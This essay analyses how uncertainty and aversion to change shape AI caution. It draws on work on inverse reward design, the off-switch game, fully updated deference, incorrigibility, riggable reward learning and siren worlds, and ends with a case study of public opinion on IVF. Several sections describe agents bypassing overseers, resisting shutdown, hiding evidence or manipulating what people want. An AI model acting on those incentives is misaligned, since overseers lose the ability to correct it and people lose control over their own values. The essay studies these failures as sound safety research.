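The robot also learns from mistakes that people can see and survive. In the comments, Dai asked how the AI would discover an error that nobody notices, such as the designers giving a value of zero, with no uncertainty, to a kind of computation that is in fact terrible. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was aspirational and underdeveloped.

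Armstrong also said that some of what the post calls uncertainty is fuzziness, which even complete knowledge of the universe and human brains would not resolve. Dai objected that an agent with a permanently fuzzy goal might waste vast resources on things that people could have valued but don't. Armstrong would accept that loss to avoid the likely failure of maximizing the wrong goal. If Armstrong is right about fuzziness, the agent would still have some of its caution even if it knew all the facts.

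Another of Armstrong's examples concerns how an agent might leave the familiar range safely. An AI learns cancer surgery from records of human surgeons, each with a score based on how many cancerous cells remained. If it copies the surgeons and uses a scalpel, it will do little better than they did. It could remove the growth more thoroughly with a laser, or even more thoroughly by dissolving the patient in acid. Neither the laser nor the acid appears in the records, and the acid would score higher.

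The AI can tell the laser from the acid by looking at what else has accompanied high scores in the past. Patients whose operations went well tended to live for years afterwards, thank the surgeon and pay more tax. If the AI raises the score only as far as these other results still follow, it can't use the acid, but it can use the laser, because the laser still produces those results even though the method is new.

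The pattern also contains things nobody wants. Successfully treated patients complained more about pain because they had less else to complain about, and were more prone to dementia because they lived longer. An AI that preserved the whole pattern would cause some unnecessary pain and avoid reducing the risk of dementia. To prevent this, it has to ask people which features it may ignore or improve and rely on their answers. Armstrong proposes that the AI begin with small changes and become less cautious as it gets feedback.

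### Planning for the worst in Inverse Reward Design

An earlier method makes a robot avoid anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer doesn't think of lava, but the robot encounters some after training. If it follows the reward function literally, it may drive into the lava.

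Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. The robot assumes that the designer probably chose a function that works well in the training environment. In symbols, if w is a candidate for the true goal, the probability that the designer writes a given proxy is proportional to

exp(β × the true reward, according to w, of the behaviour the proxy produces in training),

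where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Since the training ground has no lava, a goal that punishes lava and a goal that ignores it fit the evidence equally well. The robot's belief about lava therefore remains as uncertain as it was at the start.

Averaging over those beliefs would discard the uncertainty again, so the robot draws a sample of possible goals and picks the route whose worst case is best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps in which 5% of the squares were lava, and the robot drove into lava much less often than one that took its reward literally. It avoided lava even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a reward function, linear in the raw readings, that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels,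 and estimate how uncertain that function was.

Planning for the worst case also needs a point of comparison. If the designer fixes the value of one option at zero under every possible goal, the robot will pick that option unless the alternative is better under all of them. If the starting position is fixed at zero, a very uncertain robot will try to stay where it is. In the tests, the robot did best when zero stood for its average experience in training. The designer's choice of zero determines what the robot falls back on when it is unsure, much as someone has to decide what counts as familiar if caution is read as a human value.

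This robot can avoid unknown terrain without assuming that it is usually bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. The follow-up *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose possible rewards have low variance, and both good and bad surprises raise variance.

More recent work also lets a designer change how a robot chooses without changing its beliefs. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that infers a range of possible rewards from an expert's behaviour, then chooses actions either by the average reward or by a risk-averse rule that accounts for the uncertainty. Suppose crossing an unknown tile is worth 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and going around it is reliably worth 5. A robot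 that maximizes the average crosses. If it instead ranks routes by the average minus two standard deviations, crossing scores 2, so the robot goes around.

### Values missing from the hypotheses

An agent can only be uncertain among the possibilities it represents. If the robot in the lava example saw terrain only as colour values, probably none of the reward functions it considered would come close to the true one, and we could not expect it to perform well. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski generalises this objection. Bayesian methods often need one of the agent's hypotheses to be true to guarantee good results. But an agent is a small part of the world it is trying to describe, so its hypotheses will probably all be false to some degree. Its beliefs may then never settle, however much evidence it collects.

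Including the true values among the hypotheses may not be enough either. Demski calculates that if they have a probability below one half, the best-scoring plan could still make true value as low as possible, provided it scores well enough on the other hypotheses.

Armstrong agreed in the comments that the true values must be among the hypotheses. Armstrong plans to define what people want as the output of a procedure that builds preferences from evidence, so a large enough set of possibilities would include the right answer by definition. The agent also wouldn't have to foresee every problem, as long as it had standards for recognizing problems when they arose. The one-half threshold applies only if true value grows roughly in proportion to resources, and it may not hold if value is fragile, as in Armstrong's example with 1,005 quantities.

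Demski doubted that a large enough set of hypotheses would be available in practice, and preferred methods that do not assume the set contains the truth, partly because people may not have an exact utility function. Another commenter suggested a weaker requirement, that every plan unacceptable under the true values also be unacceptable under at least one hypothesis in the set. This protects people only if the agent rejects a plan whenever one hypothesis makes it unacceptable, because an agent that averages its hypotheses may still choose that plan.

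Demski's other objection concerns calibration, which requires that the agent's estimates are not systematically too high or too low at any level. Suppose an agent finds that plans it scores above 0.99 are worth 0.5 on average. It can lower those scores, and its top-ranked plan might then be one it scored at 0.989. This correction works for mistakes the agent has made often enough to notice, but it gives little protection against extremal Goodhart, because the agent has rarely or never seen how extreme outcomes turn out.

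The noise level σ is also hard to calibrate for extreme outcomes. In the sleep example, the agent has to use errors it made at much smaller distances to estimate σ at distance 8. If it sets σ to 10 instead of 40, k rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the corrected value of the sleepless world rises from 42 to 108. The agent then abolishes sleep while still believing that most large changes make things worse. A history of human overconfidence, like the one Armstrong's robot uses, would give the agent a reason to raise σ, but that history also comes from the familiar range.

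## What each reading predicts as evidence grows

Suppose an agent can carry out only one of two plans. The modest plan is certain to be worth 10, where leaving things as they are is worth 0. The radical plan would remake most of daily life, and the agent estimates its value at 30, leaving its strangeness aside.

An agent that adopts the value reading (the value agent) subtracts a penalty of 25 because people dislike such a strange world. That leaves 5, so it chooses the modest plan.

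The epistemic agent, which adopts the epistemic reading, applies no penalty but does not take the 30 at face value. Before estimating anything, it expected radical plans to be worth 0 on average, with a variance of 100. Each estimate has a noise variance of 400. By the shrinkage formula, the plan's expected worth after n independent estimates that average 30 is

30 × 100/(100 + 400/n) = 30n/(n + 4).

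After one estimate, the epistemic agent values the radical plan at 6, so it also chooses the modest plan. After two, the value is 10 and the agent is indifferent. A third estimate raises it to 12.9, and the agent switches to the radical plan. The value agent still puts the radical plan at 5, because it subtracts 25 from the estimated value of 30, and more estimates near 30 only confirm that value.

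The two agents will choose differently only if the plan keeps looking good. After a first estimate of 30, the epistemic agent expects the next one to be about 6, its current best guess of the plan's worth. If the plan is really worth 5, the estimates will settle near 5 and both agents will keep refusing it. To tell the agents apart, an observer needs a radical plan that really is good and enough evidence to show it.

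### Errors that the estimates share

The switch at the third estimate also depends on the errors being independent. Surveys of people who have never lived in anything like the new world may all share an error that a larger sample would not remove.

Let the noise in each estimate consist of a shared error with a variance of 300 and an independent part with a variance of 100. A single estimate is then exactly as noisy as before, but averaging reduces only the independent part. The expected worth after n estimates becomes

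30 × 100/(100 + 300 + 100/n) = 30n/(4n + 1).

The epistemic agent's expected value for the radical plan is 6 after one estimate, 6.7 after two and 6.9 after three, and it never exceeds 7.5. The agent will refuse the plan even after a thousand favourable surveys, although it does not penalise strangeness. Lasting caution therefore does not prove that an agent holds the value reading.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived general limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that a set of sources with related errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the ceiling on precision tends to be very low. In the example, an unlimited number of surveys provides only as much precision as one and a third independent estimates.

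A different kind of evidence can raise the expected worth above the ceiling. Suppose the agent also runs trials in small volunteer communities. The trials' shared error has the same variance as the surveys' but is unrelated to it. If two surveys and two trials average 30, the expected worth rises to 10.9 and the epistemic agent chooses the radical plan, while the value agent stays at 5. An observer therefore learns more from an agent's response to a new kind of evidence than from its response to more of the old kind.

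The epistemic agent also has to know that the errors are shared. If it treats a hundred surveys as independent, it will estimate the plan at 28.8, when the correct estimate is about 7.5. Each new survey will raise its confidence while adding little information.

### Learning how much people mind

Caution that fades doesn't prove the epistemic reading either, because the value agent has to learn the strength of the dislike, c, from what people say and do, and can get it wrong. Suppose the radical plan is at a distance of 5 and the agent first estimates c at 5, which gives the penalty of 25. If the agent learns that c is 3, the penalty falls to 15 and the plan is worth 15, so the agent switches to it. If c turns out to be 7, the plan is worth −5.

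The two agents change their minds in response to different evidence. Proof that the plan would deliver the promised health and leisure should change the epistemic agent's mind but not the value agent's. The value agent should respond to signs that people mind strangeness less than it thought, even if it learns nothing new about health or leisure.

Many observations provide evidence about both whether a plan works and how much people mind its strangeness. If volunteers live contentedly in a trial community, the agent learns that the plan works and that its strangeness bothered them little. A cleaner test would give the agent the community's medical and economic results without telling it how the volunteers felt about the change.

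### What each agent would pay to find out

The agents can differ in what they investigate even when they choose the same plan. After one estimate, the epistemic agent puts the radical plan's worth at 6, with a standard deviation of about 9. If it could learn the exact worth before choosing, it would take the plan whenever that worth was above 10. It would gain 1.9 on average by doing this, so it would give up as much as 1.9 to learn the exact worth.

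A second independent estimate is worth about 0.25. A second estimate that shares an error with the first is worth only about 0.002, and an unlimited number of them only 0.03. Clemen and Winkler likewise found that the value of adding dependent sources can level off far below the value of perfect information. An epistemic agent that understood its errors would therefore soon lose interest in surveys and look for something else to test.

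A value agent that is sure of the 30 would gain nothing from any of this, but it would gain from learning about c. Suppose the penalty is equally likely to be 10 or 40. The average is still 25, and the agent still prefers the modest plan. If it could find out which penalty is right, it would take the radical plan, worth 20, when the penalty is 10, and keep the modest plan, worth 10, when the penalty is 40. Its average result would rise from 10 to 15, so finding out is worth 5.

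Few real agents would fit this description exactly. A value agent with some doubt about the estimate of 30 would find a test worthwhile if it might show that the plan's other merits exceed 35, enough to outweigh the penalty and the modest plan combined.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

If the radical plan is irreversible, the epistemic agent has a reason to wait even after the plan ranks first. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied permanent development of natural areas whose value is uncertain. Preserving an area for now lets a decision-maker learn more before choosing. Economists call the value of this opportunity quasi-option value, or option value for short, and it exists even if the decision-maker does not dislike risk.

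After three independent estimates, the radical plan has an expected value of 12.9, compared with 10 for the modest plan. If the agent will soon learn the radical plan's exact value, waiting raises the expected value to 14.7, because the agent can choose the modest plan if the radical one turns out to be worth less than 10. The agent should therefore wait if the delay would lose less than the 1.8 gained. If the radical plan could be reversed without loss, the agent could start it immediately and undo it if the results were poor.

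Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives the general rule that a decision-maker should act now only if the plan's advantage over never acting exceeds the sum of two benefits of waiting. Here that advantage is 2.9. The first benefit is the value of learning, which is 1.8. The second is the value of still being able to carry out the plan later even if the agent learns nothing, which is 2.9 minus the value lost by delaying. The agent should therefore act now only if delaying would lose more than 1.8, the same answer as before.

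OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, emphasizes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. An epistemic agent that expects only more surveys with the same shared error therefore has almost no reason to wait for them. Delay can also do irreversible harm. A government that postpones action on climate change may avoid wasting money, but it may also allow permanent warming.

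Option value varies widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. It was far larger in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that they wanted compensation for committing now instead of learning for another year, and that this compensation was more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the cleanup. Some human reluctance about permanent change may therefore be a wish to learn first, and an agent should not record that wish as a dislike of the change.

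If the value agent has no doubts about the plan's merits, it has no reason to wait for more evidence about them. It may still wait to learn how much people mind the plan.

### Whether humility runs out

An agent that doubts its estimates also has a reason to let people overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always judges correctly, the robot never gains by bypassing them, because they will stop only actions that would make things worse. The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes less uncertain, and reaches zero when it is certain.

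In the running example, a person could either approve the radical plan or send the agent back to the modest one. The table compares letting this person decide with the agent's own best choice, again with independent estimates that average 30:

| Estimates | Expected worth of radical plan | Gain if the person never errs | Gain if the person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
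| 2 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 21.4 | 0.03 | −0.5 |

After ten estimates, the agent would rather bypass a person who makes occasional mistakes. This is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers could keep the agent deferring by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful, especially if it had many options.

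The person is the robot's only source of information in this game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has developed this into a broader objection called the problem of fully updated deference.

The objection is that the agent defers only because people's reactions carry information about what is valuable. The agent can observe those reactions, update its own estimates, and act on those estimates. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. Doubts that no evidence could settle do not give it one, because an agent that maximizes expected value averages over them. An agent that foresees this may resist being switched off today, since that would prevent it from learning and acting later.

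Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates how an agent can be unsure about one part of its goal and completely wrong about the rest. In his example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, but it has no doubt that it should make paperclips.

Defenders of uncertain agents answer that a fully informed agent may deserve its confidence. If its prior gave the true values some probability and it read the evidence correctly, a plan it rates at 21.4 after ten independent estimates is very probably better than the modest one, and the person who vetoes it is probably mistaken. On this view, the danger comes from a bad prior or misread evidence, not from updating.

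This reply is correct, but it assumes that the designers made no mistakes. People wanted an off switch largely as protection in case the designers had made one.

Defenders can also say that full information is a long way off, which is especially plausible for extreme outcomes. If the agent knows that its ten estimates share an error, it still gains 2.3 by deferring to someone who knows better, compared with 0.03 if the errors are independent. But the larger gain depends on the agent recognizing the shared error and the person not making it too.

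### Mistakes the agent cannot discover

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how badly an agent can behave when its designers have made a mistake. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) models a robot that tries to maximize a reward that only a person fully knows. An incorrigible robot resists correction.

In Carey's game, the robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows what the risky path is worth and can advise the robot. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the bad case at 54 instead of −50. A faulty robot prefers the risky path in both cases, so no advice can change its choice. The fault and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which contributes a loss of 2.5 to the average outcome. All the other cases together contribute a gain of at most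 about 1.5.

A shutdown button does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot expects to gain 54 by carrying on. Carey then supposes that the designers hard-code obedience to the button. The person can order the safe path and then a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe path and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores that order but shuts down when told to. The average gain is 0.9. This protection fails if the faulty robot can find a route on which the button doesn't work.

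Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down, but a large reward makes working robots shut themselves down too. A reward equal to whatever the robot expects to lose should make it indifferent to shutdown, but in Carey's simple version the robot still avoids the button if doing so brings even a slight benefit.

More evidence cannot correct the faulty robot, because the sign error affects how the robot turns every piece of evidence into value, and all its hypotheses contain the error. The theorems that support deference assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct given its evidence, and the sign error violates this assumption. Carey chose numbers that make a rare fault disastrous, so the game proves that such failures are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

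A fixed penalty for strangeness would not prevent this failure either, because an overestimate this large would outweigh it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify, and an agent that has no incentive to remove the module even if much of the agent's other code is wrong.

### Ways to make humility last

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, looked for ways to detect a wrong model before it does harm. They simulated robots that learn what a person wants from the person's orders. As the robots learned, they obeyed less, until they followed only the orders that were best for the person. Robots with a correct model did better than blindly obedient ones, but robots whose models left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse. Robots whose models included irrelevant features erred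 towards obedience, so Milli and colleagues recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether its model can make sense of them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. Carey describes a robot that would pass the test and then fail. It cannot tell a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action and predicts the person's orders perfectly. After the trial, it performs the bad action every time. A trial limited to familiar outcomes would also miss any feature that matters only in extreme ones.

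Recent papers specify more precisely when uncertainty leads a robot to defer to people. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, if people sometimes choose badly, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that this uncertainty must be calibrated and that the robot must regard people's interventions as reasonably rational. Both of these conditions are harder to meet for extreme outcomes, because the robot cannot easily check its calibration there and people may judge such outcomes badly.

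A robot can also be too confident before it has learned much. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The person wants a shape that requires the next block to go on the side. The robot assigns a higher probability to another shape, which allows the block to go on the side or on top. If the robot initially gives the person's shape a probability of 0.2 and the person places the block on the side, the probability rises only to 0.33, and the robot builds the wrong shape. If the initial probability is below one third, no placement by the person can prevent this.

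This robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of tasks, a robot can overcome the problem by treating people's actions as deliberate signals. People can then convey any of the goals the robot considers, whatever it believed at the start. The proof does not cover goals the robot does not consider, so it does not solve Carey's problem.

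Some researchers seek safeguards that rely less on doubt. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the same kind of game, in which the robot may also block or cause a shutdown. As its title indicates, the paper combines uncertainty with preferences that leave some options unranked and utilities in which one consideration can outweigh any amount of another.

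An agent can also stop asking for help without losing its caution about new things. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that considers enough of the most probable models of the world to cover, say, 95% of its belief. It then picks the policy whose worst result under those models is best. It sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person. They prove that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero, while the agent's performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's. With enough pessimism, the agent will also probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before.

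The caution can last because the agent learns mainly about the consequences of what it and the mentor do. Its models' predictions converge for those actions but may still differ for actions nobody has tried. The proof assumes that the true model of the world is among those the agent considers and that the agent observes its true reward. It therefore does not cover a sign error like Carey's.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) obtain a related result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* for an agent that asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. If one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, no agent can guarantee a good result without further information. But if a mentor can show the agent the right action, and what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, it can do nearly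 as well as the mentor in the long run while asking less and less often.

The long run may be very long, because in a world that varies along ten dimensions, the agent would need about four million times as many steps to halve the guaranteed upper limit on its average shortfall. The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is. A surgeon can show an AI how to handle an unusual operation, but nobody has experience of a world in which most of daily life has been remade. A mentor who misjudges that world will pass the mistake on to the agent.

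## What each reading predicts after people endorse drastic change

Suppose trials of a life without sleep go well, and a large majority votes to abolish sleep. An agent that has so far refused to abolish it must decide how to treat the vote. Endorsement can be evidence that the outcome is good, as when a hotel's guests recommend it. It can reflect a change in what people want, as when someone who hated coffee at fifteen loves it at thirty. It can also be permission to act. A patient who signs a consent form gives the surgeon permission, but no new information about whether the operation will work.

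A vote to eliminate the need for sleep can provide evidence about the change, show that people's values have shifted, and authorize the change, all at once. Some voters may have learned from trials that sleepless people flourish, while others may have stopped minding the idea. The epistemic agent looks for evidence in the vote about how the change would turn out, while the value agent checks whether people still mind it. Neither agent needs permission unless its designers add a rule that requires it.

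### Whose dislike the agent serves

The earlier choice was between a modest plan worth 10 and a radical plan worth 30, minus a penalty of 25 for its strangeness. The value agent scores the radical plan at 5. The agent's designers have to decide whether the penalty represents how much people dislike that strangeness now or how much they dislike it later.

If the agent serves the dislike people have now, it still scores the radical plan at 5 even if everyone later comes to want it. If people were about to carry out the plan themselves, the agent would expect 5 instead of 10, and it would give up as much as 5 to stop them. It could do that by hiding favourable trial results so that people never come to want the plan.

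This version gets some cases right. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, even though they would not miss the caring afterwards, so an agent that kept the pill from them would be doing what they want. But this version would also protect all their other current attitudes just as firmly, including those they would be glad to outgrow.

If the agent instead serves whatever people want at the time, their approval removes the penalty, so the radical plan scores 30 and the agent carries it out. But the agent now gains by making people stop minding strangeness. With people as they are, the best it can score is 10. If it first changes them so that strangeness no longer bothers anyone, it can score 30, so it would accept a loss of up to 20 to change them. It wouldn't have to lie to do this, since years of films set in sleepless worlds, or a drug, might be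 enough.

### How an agent can steer what it learns

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse this incentive in agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. Their example is a child torn between banking and medicine who will adopt the career recommended by the first parent they ask. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, and a child who settles on it gets a reward of 10, compared with 1 for medicine.

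If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact that the child cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process uninfluenceable. But suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. The child can then choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. This makes the process riggable, meaning that the agent's actions shift the goal it can expect to end up with. The child asks the mother, even if asking her loses a point under either goal, because the banker goal still yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and the doctor goal yields only 1.

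In simulations on a small grid, a riggable agent also avoided learning the correct goal. Both parents would have said doctor, but until the agent asked, its goal was an even mixture of the two careers. Asking would have made medicine its only goal, so the agent never asked and went straight for the money. It earned 4.9 on the mixed goal but −0.1 on the correct one, where it could have earned 0.9.

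The value agent that follows people's current wants is in the same position as the child. People who do not mind strangeness are easier to satisfy, so the agent has a reason to look for evidence that people have stopped minding it and to avoid surveys that might show they still do.

An agent can manipulate the process that sets its goal even if it cannot change the average goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent whose colour depends on a coin toss and who is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded if white wins, so the process is not riggable by their definition. The agent still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, an agent that could not reduce people's total dislike of change might redirect that dislike towards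 changes it had no reason to make.

Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing.

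A designer could likewise tell the value agent to serve the dislike people would have had without it. That removes the agent's reason to alter people's dislike, but it also discards anything worthwhile the agent taught them. If people were reassured about sleeplessness by trials that only the agent could have run, the penalty stays at 25, because they would never have seen those trials without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. Designers who want to keep correcting the agent must therefore accept some risk that it will influence the corrections.

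### Approval as evidence

The epistemic agent uses approval differently. Suppose it gives another radical plan a 20% chance of being worth 30 and an 80% chance of being worth −20. The expected value is 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10, so it prefers the modest plan, which is still worth a sure 10. It then describes the radical plan to people who are good judges but not perfect ones. They approve with probability 0.9 if the plan is good and 0.1 if it is bad. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved plan is good is

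(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.69.

If people approve the drastic plan, its expected value rises to about 14.6 and the agent proceeds. If they disapprove, it falls to about −18.6 and the agent keeps the modest plan. People approve just 26% of the time, so being able to ask raises the agent's average result only from 10 to 11.2.

Suppose the agent could run a campaign that makes people approve 90% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Their approval would then leave the probability that the plan is good at 0.2 and its expected value at −10. An agent that models its own influence correctly would have no reason to run the campaign, because it would still choose the modest plan and would lose the 1.2 in expected value that an honest question adds. It also can't expect to raise its estimate by asking in a cleverer way. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted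 by how likely each answer is, is 0.26 × 14.6 − 0.74 × 18.6, which equals the −10 it started with.

This protection depends on what the agent is trying to estimate. If the plan's worth depends on wants that the agent cannot alter, its questions can reveal that worth but not change it. If "worth" means how well the plan satisfies whatever people want afterwards, the epistemic agent also gains by making people easier to please, even though it doesn't penalize strangeness.

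The protection also fails if the agent misjudges its influence. An agent that treats the campaign's approval as honest will value the plan at 14.6 when the right figure is −10, and each time it proceeds it does 20 worse on average than the modest plan would have done. A much smaller mistake is enough to make the choice wrong. The table keeps the approval rate for good plans at 90% and varies the rate for bad ones:

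| How often people approve a bad plan | Expected value after approval |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6 |
| 15% | 10.0 |
| 30% | 1.4 |
| 50% | −4.5 |
| 90% | −10.0 |

At 15%, approval no longer gives the agent a reason to prefer the radical plan. An enthusiastic presentation could easily raise the rate by five points without making any false statements, and people's poor judgement of unfamiliar worlds could raise it further. An agent trained to win approval might learn this style without representing it as persuasion, and so would not correct for its effect.

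### Worlds chosen for the approval they win

An agent can also obtain misleading approval by choosing what to show people. Armstrong imagines an evil superintelligent AI that can only design future worlds and show them to people, and any world they approve comes into being exactly as designed. The AI would design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which is full of hidden suffering but irresistibly attractive to anyone who inspects it. It could hide the suffering because a whole future is far more complicated than any set of checks people could run on it.

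Armstrong's siren world looks complicated, wrong and frightening at first. Then something in it intrigues the viewer, who looks closer and seems to discover what they had always valued. Every later doubt ends up strengthening that impression. Yudkowsky's invented world, in which people treated science as a secret, also became attractive as its details filled in. So an agent cannot conclude that a world is good just because people's dislike of it fades as they learn more.

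If siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search for worlds that people would approve of can find them without an evil designer. Armstrong grants that there may be far more good worlds than siren worlds, since hiding misery takes extra machinery. But the search will also find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which don't have to hide any suffering and do whatever makes an inspector approve, at the expense of everything else. A good world will rarely outscore them, because happy people don't spend their time trying to convince an inspector that they are happy.

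Suppose a search finds 1,000 good worlds with approval scores of 90 and ten marketing worlds with scores of 99. An agent that takes the highest score always gets a marketing world. An agent that picks at random among all the worlds above 85 gets a good one 99% of the time. Armstrong recommends this kind of restraint, such as settling for an acceptable world instead of looking for the best one, or searching only a small number of realistic futures. For example, 25 yes-or-no policy decisions lead to about 33 million futures. Armstrong thinks a marketing world is unlikely to be among them, provided none of the decisions puts an approval-seeking AI in charge. But nobody knows how common misleading worlds are, so nobody can say how large a search is safe.

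The rates in the table therefore depend on how the epistemic agent found the plan. If it picked the plan at random and then asked people whether they approved, 10% might be the right approval rate for bad plans. If it picked the plan because people would approve of it, their approval was almost certain from the start, so it is almost no evidence about whether the plan is good.

### The case of in vitro fertilization

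In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, is a real change that many people once found repugnant and most now accept. It is much less extreme than abolishing sleep, since it left most people's lives as they were, but there are records of what people thought of it before and after.

Two kinds of objection to IVF were common before the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. One concerned health. *A Baby Named Louise* (Long, 2026) recounts that the biophysicist James Watson predicted "a lot of mistakes" and that the bioethicist Leon Kass expected the method to cause deformities. Britain's Medical Research Council rejected a funding application in 1971 after its reviewers raised similar fears. The other objection was that IVF was wrong even if the babies were healthy. Kass (1979) recalled concluding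 in 1972 that it would be foolish to acquire and use such powers over human reproduction.

Polls suggest that American opinion of IVF changed quickly, although the evidence for the earlier opinion is poor. *Pandora's Baby*, Weber's review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, cites a 1969 poll in which more than half of American adults thought IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood were against God's will. Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* describes a Gallup poll that began ten days after the first IVF birth. In that poll, 60% of Americans favoured IVF, 28% opposed it, and 53% said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child. Weber treats the two polls as the same survey repeated, but the earlier one grouped IVF with two other practices and the later one mentioned that IVF could help couples who would otherwise be childless, so the wording may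 explain some of the shift.

The advocacy group Center for Genetics and Society denies that public opinion of IVF turned around, and says the public reacted with fascination and approval in 1978. That is a fair description of August 1978, but it doesn't show what people thought earlier, because by August almost everyone had heard about a healthy baby.

If people disliked IVF mainly because they feared it would harm children, their later acceptance looks like learning. Long's history supports this. The scientists behind IVF knew that medical and media support depended on showing that it was safe. Doctors ran more than 60 tests on the newborn Louise Brown, and her parents' contract with a newspaper withheld part of the fee if she had a serious malformation. Brown later wrote that any defect might have allowed critics to block further IVF.

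But one healthy baby is weak evidence about a rate of birth defects. If IVF caused serious defects in 30% of babies, compared with 3% ordinarily, the first baby would still have had a 70% chance of being healthy. That chance would have been 97% if IVF was safe, so the healthy birth should have raised the odds of safety by a factor of only about 1.4. The birth did refute the stronger claim that IVF could not produce a normal child. If the polls are right about how far opinion moved, something besides the evidence about safety probably helped move it.

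Presentation may have helped people accept IVF. *To Mrs Brown… A Daughter*, a 1978 television documentary, showed many pictures of a six-week-old baby with soft blonde hair and big blue eyes. According to *Looking into the Test Tube*, a study of IVF on British television, the film let the scientists and its producer frame what the technology meant. The pictures were genuine and the baby was healthy, but an appealing baby would have made good television even if later IVF births had a high rate of defects.

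In repeated Australian polls, support for IVF for infertile married couples kept rising, from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. A slow rise of that size fits several explanations, including familiarity, the growing number of healthy children born through IVF, and younger respondents replacing older ones. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* compares the 28% of Americans who opposed IVF in 1978 with the 12% who called it morally wrong in 2013, but these figures don't measure a decline in opposition, because people can oppose a procedure without thinking it immoral.

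Some objections to IVF have outlasted others. In a 2024 Gallup poll, *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable, but only 49% accepted destroying the frozen embryos it produces, and 43% thought this wrong. Among weekly churchgoers, 63% accepted IVF itself, compared with 91% of those who seldom or never attend services. Decades of healthy children could answer the worry about deformity, but they could not settle the moral status of embryos, and many people still hold the belief behind that objection even though IVF is now familiar.

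The objection that IVF is unnatural is harder to classify, because no fact about Louise Brown shows that the procedure is natural. People who dropped the objection may have used "unnatural" to express a vague expectation of harm, which the births then removed, or they may have cared about naturalness itself and stopped caring. Pollsters never asked for reasons in enough detail to tell which.

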